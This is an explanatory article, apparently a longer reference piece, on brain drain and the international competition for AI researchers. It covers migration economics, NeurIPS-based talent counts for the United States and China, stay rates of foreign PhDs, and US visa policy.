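# Brain drain and the international competition for AI talent

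## What is brain drain, and who loses when a researcher leaves?

Brain drain is the emigration of skilled people, seen as a loss to the place they leave. Economists have disagreed for sixty years about whether it is a loss. Some use the term brain gain for the idea that migration can raise a country's stock of skills, for example when the chance to emigrate leads more people to get an education. Others describe brain circulation, in which migrants return or send back knowledge, money and contacts, and both countries can benefit. These ideas grew out of arguments about the emigration of British scientists and, later, of doctors and nurses from poorer countries. Governments and universities now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), a field in which researchers often change countries and companies hire many of them away from universities.

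### A British complaint

British officials worried about scientists leaving for the United States well before the public did, and from 1958 they sent recruitment boards to North America to win some of them back. *The Royal Society and the 'brain drain'* (Gregory, Balmer and Godwin, 2009) dates the public row to 1963, when the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on the subject. The phrase "brain drain" is a few years older, according to *Migration of Academic Staff to and from the UK* (Bekhradnia and Sastry, 2014).

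The Society had lost nine of its own Fellows to emigration in five years. It surveyed more than 500 heads of university departments and estimated that about 60 university staff a year were leaving for good, a rate that had tripled in a decade. About 140 more people, or 12% of new PhDs, left each year soon after finishing their doctorates. Although these numbers are not large, the press played them up. Time magazine reported that 16 leading scientists had announced their departure within four days, and quoted a London headline, "Another one down the brain drain". American salaries were up to four times higher, but the magazine gave more weight to prestige, independence and research facilities as reasons for leaving.

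The 1963 survey counted only the people who left, a flaw that still turns up in discussions of AI talent. When the Society studied the question again in 1987, it also counted arrivals and found 740 academic emigrants and 556 immigrants over ten years, a net loss of fewer than 20 people a year. Bekhradnia and Sastry estimated that from 1995 to 2003, 1.4 academics arrived for each one who left. Almost all the highly cited British researchers who went abroad later came back.

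### Two views of the loss

Economists took up the subject in the late 1960s. In *The International Flow of Human Capital* (1966), Grubel and Scott complained that nearly everyone was discussing the brain drain without a theory. They reported that Norway was losing 24.1% of its new engineers to the United States each year and France 1.2%, but their main contribution was an argument that such losses hurt almost nobody who stayed.

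They argued that if a country is an association of people whose welfare its leaders try to raise, it should welcome any emigration that makes the emigrant better off and leaves the others no worse off. In a competitive market, employers pay workers the value of what they add to output. When an engineer leaves, the country therefore loses her output, but it also stops paying her an equal amount in wages. Average income may fall, but the people who stay are no poorer.

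Grubel and Scott allowed for exceptions. Output suffers until someone trains a replacement. There may also be externalities, benefits to other people that the market does not pay for, but the country loses these permanently only if they depend on the person rather than the profession. If a doctor's work benefits her neighbourhood in ways nobody pays for, her replacement's work will too. Grubel and Scott also rejected the idea that emigrants owe a debt for their schooling. Each generation pays for the education of the next, and an emigrant usually takes along the children whose schooling her taxes would have paid for.

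When a scientist emigrates, the home country could end up with more knowledge than if the scientist had stayed. Published research is free to everyone, and a scientist with better equipment and livelier colleagues will probably produce more of it.

Jagdish Bhagwati and Koichi Hamada challenged the assumption of competitive wages in 1974. *The Brain Drain* (Commander, Kangasniemi and Winters, 2004) describes their model. Unions set skilled workers' pay, partly by looking at what the same professions earn abroad, and unskilled workers then push for raises to keep up. Pay rises above the level at which employers will hire everybody, so some workers in both groups are unemployed. Emigration helps by removing some job-seekers, but the closer link with foreign labour markets also pushes up pay claims and makes a degree look more attractive, so more people enrol at the state's expense and some of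 them end up without work. If an emigrant was earning less than she contributed, the country also loses the difference. *Domestic Distortions, Imperfect Information and the Brain Drain* (Hamada and Bhagwati, 1975) extended the analysis to overqualified workers and to employers who cannot judge the quality of the people they hire.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how labour markets and public budgets work in the country of origin. If wages reflect what people contribute and replacements come quickly, Grubel and Scott are right. Bhagwati and Hamada's case becomes stronger the more a country subsidises degrees and rations jobs.

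Bhagwati proposed a "tax on brains," which Docquier and Rapoport (2012) describe in *Globalization, Brain Drain, and Development*. Skilled emigrants would pay an extra income tax in their new country, which would pass the money to their old one. He argued that the tax would compensate those left behind and that it was fair, since skilled emigrants earn high incomes partly because immigration rules keep others out. Governments never adopted it. One objection is that many emigrants paid for their own education or got it abroad. Another is that some are escaping corruption or discrimination, which the tax could reward. A later version would tax only those who keep their old citizenship, but Docquier and Rapoport point out that the people most willing to give it up tend to come from the countries that emigration hurts most.

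### How a country can gain from losing people

In the late 1990s, Andrew Mountford, Oded Stark and co-authors, and then Michel Beine with Docquier and Rapoport made a new argument about the decision to study. If a degree brings a chance of a much better-paid job abroad, the expected return to education rises and more people enrol. Most of them will never leave. Whether the home country gains depends on whether the extra graduates who stay outnumber the graduates who leave.

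The arithmetic is short. Let *e* be the share of people who get educated and *p* the share of the educated who leave, and suppose that nobody else leaves. The educated share among those who stay is then

(1 − *p*)*e* / (1 − *pe*).

Suppose 10% of a country's people are educated when migration is impossible. The border then opens and 20% of the educated leave. If *e* is the share of people educated before anyone leaves, the educated share of those who remain is 0.8*e* / (1 − 0.2*e*). The table shows the results for a population of 1,000.

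| Get educated | Leave | Educated who stay | All who stay | Educated share of stayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| 120 | 24 | 96 | 976 | 9.8% |
| 125 | 25 | 100 | 975 | 10.3% |
| 130 | 26 | 104 | 974 | 10.7% |

If nobody changes their plans, the share drops to 8.2%, which is the classic brain drain. Setting the formula equal to 10% gives 0.8*e* = 0.1 − 0.02*e*, so the share rises above 10% only if *e* exceeds about 12.2%. Keeping the same number of educated people at home takes a slightly higher *e*, 12.5%, because the population has also shrunk. That difference matters for a research field, where a country may need a minimum number of specialists as well as a high enough share.

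The gain also depends heavily on how many people leave. If half the educated leave instead of a fifth, the break-even point rises to 18.2%, and enrolment would have to rise by more than four-fifths. Docquier and Rapoport derive two conditions for a lasting gain. The emigration rate has to be fairly low, and the wage gap has to be wide enough to encourage people to study, but the country cannot be so poor that families are unable to pay for it.

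Beine, Docquier and Rapoport compared 127 developing countries and estimated that doubling the emigration rate of skilled people raises the share of natives who get educated by 5.4% after ten years and by 22.6% in the long run. Suppose 10% of a country's natives get educated and a tenth of those educated people leave. Then 9.1% of the people who stay are educated. If the emigration rate doubles to a fifth, the estimates imply that this share falls to 8.6% after ten years, a brain drain, but reaches 10.1% in the long run, a brain gain.

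That conclusion rests on a comparison between countries, and Docquier and Rapoport concede that cause and effect are hard to separate in such data. In the simulations they report, more countries lose than gain. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil are among those that gain modestly, and because they are so large, the developing world as a whole comes out ahead. Many small and medium-sized countries in Africa and Central America lose significantly. Maurice Schiff, a World Bank economist, was more sceptical, arguing in 2005 that his colleagues had exaggerated the gain and that in the long run the drain always exceeds it.

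### What happened when visas changed

Better evidence has come from sudden changes in immigration rules, which let researchers see how people respond to an opportunity they did not create. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this work in *Science*. The clearest case is nursing in the Philippines. The United States expanded visas for foreign nurses between 2000 and 2006, and 26,835 Filipino nurses moved there. Over the same years the Philippines licensed 113,775 new nurses, a net addition of 86,940. The review puts the response at nine new nurses for every one who left, while these totals give about four, but both ratios are far above one.

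Something similar happened in computing in India. When the United States relaxed its cap on H-1B visas, its main temporary visa for skilled employees, more Indians learned computer science. A 10% rise in what Indians earned in the United States raised IT employment in India by 5.8%. Some of the Indians who had emigrated returned when their visas ran out, and American companies then moved more IT work to India.

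AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies at Berkeley, popularized the term "brain circulation" for the return of people and contacts. In *The New Argonauts* (2006), she followed immigrant engineers from Silicon Valley who built businesses linking the region to their home countries. Batista and colleagues describe the same pattern among migrants from India, China, Israel and Taiwan, who supplied venture capital, knowledge and introductions that helped IT industries grow at home. Circulation does not require everyone to return. After changes in European mobility laws, each 1% increase in emigrants from a country was associated with a 0.64% rise in its patent applications over the next two years.

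The same review also describes losses. When workers from the EU's new eastern members gained access to western labour markets, labour costs at home rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, although firms adjusted over time. In Italy, the departure of young skilled people after a recession reduced the creation of new firms.

IZA World of Labor's *The brain drain from developing countries* combines the effects of migration on countries of origin in a model that compares the actual world with one without migration. In the model, migration raises income per worker in most of these countries, typically by up to 20%. Six small island and coastal states, including Barbados and Mauritius, lose more than 2%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and most of the underlying causal studies come from a few large or middle-income countries.

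In AI, the brain gain argument fits programmers and junior engineers much better than the few people who lead the field. The gain in the Philippines was so big because nursing schools could expand quickly. A country cannot produce senior machine-learning researchers at that speed, since each one needs years of supervision from somebody who already is one. If that supervisor emigrates, the students she would have trained may go too, or never start. Her training of students is close to the exception Grubel and Scott thought so rare, a benefit tied to the particular person.

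### When the leavers trained in America

In AI, unlike in the usual case of brain drain, the country that worries about losing its investment in training is often the rich one. The United States trains many foreign PhD students, and critics say it is paying to educate its competitors' scientists.

Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, tested this on a larger scale than earlier surveys could. They used a machine-learning model to match roughly 800,000 people who earned science and engineering PhDs at US universities between 1980 and 2019 with their later publications. The address on each publication shows where the author was working. They also used a language model to sort the dissertations from 2000 onwards into technology areas that the White House considers critical, including AI.

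About 10% of these scientists had left the United States five years after graduating, and 25% had left after fifteen. In AI, between 20% and 30% had left after fifteen years. Foreign nationals have made up more than 40% of graduates since the early 1990s, so most of them must be staying for a long time. About half of the recent graduates who left went to Asia, and China was the most common destination.

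Shvadron and colleagues then measured who uses the departing scientists' work by counting which countries' patents cite it. Before a scientist leaves, US patent owners account for about 70% of the world's patent citations to her work, compared with 50% for work she publishes after leaving. The destination country's share rises from 2% to 10%. The team concludes that the United States still benefits from these scientists after they leave, since it accounts for as many citations as all other countries combined.

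That conclusion is less comforting because Americans also account for about 50% of patent citations to research done abroad by anyone. Once the scientist has left, US companies use her new work about as much as they would if she had never studied there. They keep the general American advantage in turning science into products but lose the 20 percentage points that came from having her nearby.

There are further reasons for caution in applying these figures to AI. They cover only graduates with at least five linked publications, so people who went straight into companies and stopped publishing are largely missing. The fifteen-year rates describe people who graduated by 2009, before the deep learning boom changed what AI researchers could earn and where. Patent citations also trace only published papers, while much of what makes an AI researcher valuable is unpublished knowledge, such as how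 a company cleans its training data, which expensive experiments failed, and how to keep a training run stable across thousands of chips. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they move, so the destination's real gain could be well above 10%, but patents can't show by how much.

### Gains for the world, losses for a state

Unpublished know-how also weakens Grubel and Scott's most hopeful argument, that knowledge is a free good. They conceded that emigration always reduces the economic and military power of the country of origin, but they thought concern about such power was outdated. They wrote that most nations could buy weapons on the world market for less than it cost to develop them.

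That answer holds only as long as somebody is willing to sell. Governments that see AI as a source of military strength don't assume anyone will be, so they count gains and losses differently. Imagine a researcher who produces one unit of useful work a year at home and three in another country with better computers. Moving there raises world output by two units. If the results are published and the countries are friendly, the home country may well be better off. If the other country is a rival and keeps the results to itself, the home country loses one unit and the rival gains three, so the balance between them shifts by four. The move is still efficient, but it leaves the home country weaker relative to its rival. Economists who measure welfare and officials who measure advantage can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether anyone has lost.

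By the same logic, a receiving state has a reason to attract people it does not especially need, because each one is someone its rival lacks. Later evidence on immigration policy addresses how much its visa rules can help it attract them.

### Poorer countries

Most countries have an older and simpler worry, which is that they have few specialists and the best ones leave. Batista and colleagues report that 91% of Ethiopian-born PhD holders live abroad, and that 62% of the top 100 scorers in the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology do too. These engineering colleges supply many of India's computer scientists.

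In 2000, only 4.3% of Indian college graduates were living in the OECD's rich countries, according to data in Docquier and Rapoport. That average doesn't show how many of the very top graduates left, and leading AI researchers come from that group. Counts of AI conference authors show that most of those who took their first degree in India work elsewhere. India can therefore gain from emigration in one part of the labour market and lose in another. The prospect of an American job filled its computer science courses and helped build an IT industry, but it also drew away many of the people who might have led research laboratories and taught the next group of students.

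For much of Africa, even the first half of that bargain is doubtful. The gain depends on having places to study, which are unevenly spread even within countries. IZA World of Labor reports that migration raises skills and income overall in Senegal, but that Dakar and its surroundings get most of the benefit because the universities are there. A student who has to go abroad for a doctorate adds to skills at home only by coming back or staying in close touch. According to work that Batista and colleagues cite, when a US-trained African scientist returns, colleagues who never left publish 12% more. That estimate covers scientists in general, and AI may differ because a returning researcher also needs access to costly computing.

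Contact with the rest of the field matters just as much to researchers who never left, but visa refusals can limit it. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where they also find collaborators and jobs, and rich countries host most of the big ones. Canadian officials refused visas to a number of African researchers who were due to attend NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in Montreal in 2018, and did so again before the 2019 meeting in Vancouver. Researchers who can't attend can still read the papers, but it is harder to replace the conversations, through which circulation is supposed to make up for a drain.

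Organisers have responded mostly by moving the meetings. Those of ICLR, another leading conference, chose Addis Ababa for 2020 but moved the event online because of the pandemic. It was first held in Africa in 2023, in Kigali. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly for people who had trouble getting visas. African researchers have also run an annual gathering, the Deep Learning Indaba, since 2017. Students can meet established researchers there without a visa for North America or Europe, though a student from Lagos may still need one for the African host country.

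## Where do leading AI researchers come from, and where do they work?

In 2019, China had a brain drain in AI. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reported that the number of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees had grown nearly tenfold in a decade, but that many of them had left the country. By 2025, more than half of NeurIPS authors had taken their first degree in China, and more of them worked there than in the United States. These figures come from a few small research teams and depend on whom each team counts.

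### Three ways to count

The best-known method is to look up where conference-paper authors studied and worked. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that closed in 2025, did this for authors whose papers NeurIPS had accepted, using the country of their first degree as a stand-in for nationality. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats these authors as roughly the top fifth of the field, because the conference rejects at least about three-quarters of submissions.

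The main advantage of this method is that it is easy to repeat, but it produces some odd results. A student from Shanghai who goes to college in California counts as American, and a doctoral student who ran a few experiments counts as much as the professor who had the idea. The top fifth of the field is also a much larger and less selective group than it was in 2019, because NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers that year, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025.

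Professional profiles include people who never publish. Element AI, a Montreal start-up, searched LinkedIn for its early talent reports and in 2018 found about 22,000 people worldwide with doctorates and AI skills. But the profiles are self-reported, and few researchers in China use LinkedIn. A 2026 study of professional profiles by interface, a European think tank, ranks the United States and India highest in absolute numbers, but it had to exclude China's domestic workforce.

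Other counts include a wider range of research output. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, using a commercial dataset that identifies people from their publications, data repositories and models. This dataset also leaves out China, so it cannot support the report's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. Digital Science, a research-data company, covers both countries and finds 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The two US totals differ by a factor of nearly sixteen, which suggests how much definitions of "AI researcher" vary.

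Counts based on publications miss researchers at companies that have stopped publishing, and these companies now do much of the most important work. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that the AI Index lists for 2025, and universities produced one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about how they train their largest models, so a researcher who has spent three years on one may have no recent papers.

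According to 凤凰网, The Economist found that 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list suggested that half the first recruits to Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. The GPT-5 credits and the leaked list cover different kinds of staff, so they don't give an overall share.

The omission probably makes the United States look weaker than it is. Most of the secretive companies are American, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still publish a good deal. Part of the American decline at NeurIPS could therefore come from American companies publishing less, although it is hard to say how much.

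### From 2019 to 2025

The first edition of MacroPolo's series covered 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. After MacroPolo closed, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, took over the series. They published the third edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in September 2026, covering about 40% of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came from OpenReview, the site where researchers submit their papers and fill in these histories themselves. Ma and Yang processed the histories with AI tools and had people check the results.

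| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 (original edition) | 2022 (as given in 2026) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 37% | – | 57% | 69% |

The American share has fallen since 2022 by 12 points using the newer set of figures for that year, and by 8 using the older one. China's has risen by 13 or 14 points either way. Small gaps between the early editions deserve little weight, because a random sample of 675 people has a margin of error of almost four points.

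City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports a separate count by The Economist, which found that half of NeurIPS authors in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. That share is somewhat below Carnegie's 57% but broadly consistent with it.

NeurIPS accepted 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number of authors working in the United States grew by around 60%, even though their share fell from 46% to 34%, and the number working in China more than tripled.

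Institutional rankings are less reliable. Google came first in the tracker in 2022. In 2025 Peking University led, followed by Tsinghua University and KAIST, a South Korean science university that had climbed twelve places. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites another ranking of the same conference that puts Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking University third.

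Outside the two leaders, South Korea and Singapore did best. South Korea kept 77% of the researchers who took their first degree there, second only to the United States at 89%. Singapore's two main universities rose from 25th and 29th place to 13th and 16th. Europe attracted slightly more researchers than in 2022 but kept only 60% of its own, and ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the list of top institutions.

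The share of leading researchers who came from India fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and no Indian institution was on the list in either year. According to MacroPolo, nearly all leading researchers with first degrees from India worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 one in five worked in India. MacroPolo also found less movement in general, with 42% of top-tier researchers working outside their country of origin in 2022, down from 55% in 2019.

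### A gain that took decades

The Carnegie Endowment also reported that the United States "saw a net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and that China had a net loss of 1,729. Judging from the arithmetic, these figures appear to be the number of researchers working in each country minus the number who took their first degree there, rather than net migration during the year.

The sample contained 10,280 people. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 34.2% of them worked in the United States and 40.6% in China, or about 3,516 and 4,174 people. About 13% of the sample (some 1,340 people) had American first degrees, and 57% (some 5,860) had Chinese ones. The United States therefore had a net gain of roughly 2,180 people, and China had a net loss of roughly 1,690. These estimates differ from the published numbers because the origin shares are rounded; shares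 of 13.3% and 57.4% reproduce the published numbers almost exactly.

Many of the moves in these totals therefore happened years ago. A researcher who left Nanjing for an American doctorate in 2005 and never went back counts as an American gain and a Chinese loss each time the tracker samples her. The totals also cover only the sampled researchers, so they are not national figures.

The same caution applies to a ratio popular with newspapers. In 2025, 30 people with Chinese first degrees worked in the United States for every person with an American first degree who worked in China, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio compares where people work, whenever they arrived, and the one researcher in China may well be a Chinese citizen who returned after college in America. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) nonetheless presents the ratio as one researcher making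 "the reverse move" for every 30.

The Chinese-educated share of researchers working in the United States rose by four points. IANS reports this as a rise in the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States, but Chinese-educated researchers have become less likely to work abroad. If 69% now work in China, at most 31% can work elsewhere, compared with 43% in 2022. Both changes are possible because China is producing so many more researchers that a smaller fraction of them still makes up a larger share of researchers in the United States.

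### Those who stayed and those who never came

Although China's share has grown, most of the Chinese researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who worked in the United States have stayed there. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked at the 100 people in the sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

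Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdocs. More than half of those in companies worked for the largest technology firms, such as Google and Nvidia. Because the group had only 100 people, the true rate for such researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Even 79% would mean that a large majority stayed through years when the pandemic, visa trouble and federal investigations gave Chinese scientists many reasons to leave.

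The growth of the field reconciles the tracker with the follow-up. China's share of NeurIPS authors doubled between 2019 and 2025 while the number of papers quadrupled, so the number of Chinese-educated authors grew roughly eightfold. The 2019 group's decisions about where to work therefore hardly affect the total. Most of the later authors are newcomers, and a growing majority of them work in China. Sheehan and Zhuang had already seen signs of this in the 2022 data. They point out that China now has many places to do leading AI research, but had few five or ten years ago.

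The mobility section of Stanford's AI Index measures only the net flow of AI researchers and developers, the number who move in minus the number who move out. The chapter's highlights, though, report an 89% drop since 2017 in the number "moving to the United States", and an 80% drop in the last year alone. Many news reports repeated the figure as a collapse in arrivals, but net flow can shrink because fewer people arrive, more people leave, or both.

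The net flow of AI talent into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. These are twelve-month averages of what appear to be monthly figures, which would mean a net gain of nearly 3,900 people in 2022 and about 312 in 2025, a tiny addition to the 220,520 the country already had. India had the largest net loss, at 16.9, and Canada lost 7.1.

Even read this way, the number can't show whether Chinese researchers have stopped coming, because the data leave out researchers in China and so probably miss much of the movement between the two countries. It also doesn't show what caused the fall. BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) found that the decline in technology workers moving to the United States began more than two years before the recent policy changes, and attributed most of it to slower hiring by technology companies and less migration worldwide.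 The timing of the 2022 peak fits that explanation.

### How China built its pool

The most obvious source of AI researchers is the education system. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, and the United States about 500,000, according to 凤凰网. China also leads among top researchers. By The Economist's count, nine of the ten universities that taught the most NeurIPS authors as undergraduates were Chinese. Tsinghua alone taught 4% of them, and MIT, the leading American university, taught 1%.

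After their first degrees, some researchers continued their training in China with foreign employers. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and then joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues developed ResNet, a way of training very deep neural networks. Nature found that their paper on it was the most cited of the twenty-first century. He has since moved to the United States, where he teaches at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

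DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose models startled American investors in January 2025, has become the standard example of home-trained AI talent. In *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 people credited on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. These findings don't support the description of DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China" in Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*.

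That is a remarkable number for a company near the front of the field, but almost half still had some experience abroad. Eighty had worked or studied in the United States, and they were the most cited group in the pool. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten had spent their whole careers in China. US experience has also become slightly more common. In the first version of the study, Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, 24% of contributors had it, most for a single year. The newer figures give about 30%, although the two versions used different rules for including authors.

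Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions are failing to retain the people they train, since 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China. Their sample can't establish that, because it consists of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, most of whom were bound to be in China. A Chinese graduate who went to Stanford and stayed at Google would not be in it. Measuring retention requires starting with people who were in America and seeing where they went. Sheehan and Zhuang did this and found that most had stayed. The DeepSeek data are better evidence about what a Chinese company needs. It can find most of its staff at home, and it also makes good use of a smaller number who have worked abroad.

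A headcount can greatly understate the importance of a few returnees. Of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, ten went back to China. Two of them founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, a Tsinghua graduate who finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. He had interned at Google and Meta, and Apple wanted to hire him, but he returned to China and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models.

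Yang's reasons had little to do with official recruitment. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports his supervisor's recollection that Yang would have regretted it for the rest of his life if he hadn't tried to start a company. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma likewise credits a "formidable" industry at home for part of the change.

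China's government has tried to bring researchers back. In 2008 the Communist Party launched the Thousand Talents programme, which offered scientists abroad a bonus, a research budget and a senior post in China. It later added a branch for younger scientists. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang evaluated that branch in *Science* in 2023. They found that it attracted strong researchers but generally not the very best, and that the recruits published more after their return, mainly because they had more money and larger teams. The study covers science in general. A university post is probably less attractive in AI, where companies do much of the work and can offer shares and large computing budgets. The programme may have supplied professors who trained the present generation, but the rise in retention from 37% to 69% mostly concerns people it could not have recruited because they were never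 abroad.

China has been least successful at recruiting foreigners. Its K visa, introduced in October 2025, lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer, and the government also offers generous research grants. But few foreign AI researchers choose China, according to a New York Times report of October 2026, which The Straits Times republished as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The tracker's figures are consistent with this. If 69% of Chinese-educated authors work in China, then only 2–3% of the sample's authors working there took their first degrees abroad, compared with about two-thirds of those working in the United States.

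China's lead as a workplace for AI researchers therefore depends on its own graduates staying. If they left at the 2019 rate and nothing else changed, its share of NeurIPS authors would be about 22% instead of 41%.

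## Can immigration policy decide where AI researchers live?

The United States depends on AI researchers from abroad far more than China does, and most of them need a visa. In 2019, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, traced the careers of 2,000 recent AI PhDs from American universities. About 90% of the international graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. Fewer than 20% of those who left went to China, so at most about 4% of all the international graduates moved there within five years.

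In *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates*, CSET researchers Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2022) then looked at all of science and engineering over a longer period. They found that 77% of the 178,000 foreigners who earned STEM doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2015 were still living there in February 2017. The rate was 90% for Chinese graduates, 87% for Indians and 66% for everyone else. More graduates left after the dot-com crash and the recession of the late 2000s, and fewer left once the economy recovered.

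Both studies are now old, but later figures are similar. According to *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), a table from NCSES, the federal agency for science statistics, 73% of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. The rate was 75% in computing and mathematics, 83% among Chinese graduates and 86% among Indian graduates.

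The biggest change was among Indians who had been out of university longer. In 2017, 86% of those who had graduated in 2012 and 2013 were still in the country. By 2023, the rate for nearly the same group, the 2012–14 graduates, was 75%. The rate for Chinese graduates went from 86% to 85%. Indians face by far the longest wait for permanent residence, and Corrigan and colleagues had expected more of them to leave if the backlog persisted. India's own technology industry also grew in those years, so the wait may not be the only reason for the decline.

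PhDs are also unusually likely to stay. Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, another think tank, found that only half of international master's graduates stay long term. Their lower stay rate matters for the wider AI workforce because, when CSET counted, American universities were producing about 44,000 international master's graduates a year in AI-related fields and only 3,000 PhDs. All these figures predate the visa changes that began in 2025.

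### What researchers say, and what they do

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading AI conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) replied. When asked what matters when they consider moving to another country, 91% chose professional opportunities, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate, 60% personal relations, and 47% the ease of immigration or the incentives on offer. Respondents could choose as many reasons as they liked, so the percentages don't measure how much each reason mattered to them. Researchers who have never been refused a visa may also give visas little thought.

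Among respondents living in the United States, 69% called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good AI research there. The figure was 44% in Britain, 29% in Canada and between 10% and 18% in Switzerland, China, Germany and France. Yet the United States was easily the most popular destination. Among respondents living elsewhere, 58% thought they had more than a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. Many researchers seem willing to put up with a bad immigration system to get a good job.

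People who have already left give similar reasons. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot surveyed 254 recent AI PhDs from leading American programmes for *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020), and 43 of them were working abroad. Of those 43, 60% called job opportunities abroad extremely relevant to their decision, 57% family obligations and 33% the US immigration system. That 33% is only about 14 people, and it probably understates how much the immigration system mattered to foreigners, because about ten of the 43 appear to have been American citizens. If none of those ten called the system extremely relevant, the share among foreigners was a little over 40%.

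To estimate what these people would have done under different rules, which surveys can't show, economists have compared groups that the rules treated differently. Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie used the annual limit on green cards (permanent residence permits) for people from any one country. Since late 2005, this limit has caused long delays for Chinese and Indian applicants but not for most others. They found that each extra year of delay lowered the stay rate of Chinese science and engineering PhDs by 2.4 percentage points. Among Indians who faced a delay of at least five and a half years, the stay rate was 8.9 percentage points lower. Delays therefore drive some people away, but most still stay.

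Britta Glennon compared multinational companies that had relied heavily on H-1B visas with those that hadn't, after the annual cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 for fiscal 2004. The heavy users expanded more abroad, particularly in Canada, India and China. For each visa they couldn't get, companies hired about 0.4 people at their foreign offices, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. A visa limit can therefore determine where someone lives without changing who employs them. AI companies can easily hire abroad, since several of the largest American ones already have research offices in London and Zurich.

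Neither study was about AI, and the effects are probably smaller for the best-known AI researchers. They can apply for an O-1, a temporary visa with no annual cap for people of "extraordinary ability", or for a green card category with a shorter queue, while a good engineer two years out of graduate school usually can't.

### The American system

A foreign doctoral student who wants to settle in the United States normally goes through four stages. She enters on an F-1 student visa. After graduating, she can work for up to three years under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which in effect extends the student visa. Aiken and colleagues found that 84% of the non-citizen AI PhDs working in the country had used OPT at some point.

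Next an employer sponsors her for an H-1B, which lasts three years and can be renewed once. Congress allows 65,000 new ones a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Demand exceeds these limits, so officials hold a lottery. Universities are exempt from the cap, which gives them a rare advantage over companies. The last stage is the green card. No country's citizens can receive more than 7% of these in a year, and one projection that Corrigan and colleagues cite put the wait for Indians who applied in 2020 at more than 80 years.

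Presidents have used this system both to keep AI researchers out and to bring them in. In May 2020 Donald Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Officials had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September. CSET researchers later estimated that the ban, which Joe Biden kept, could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American graduate courses in science and engineering each year.

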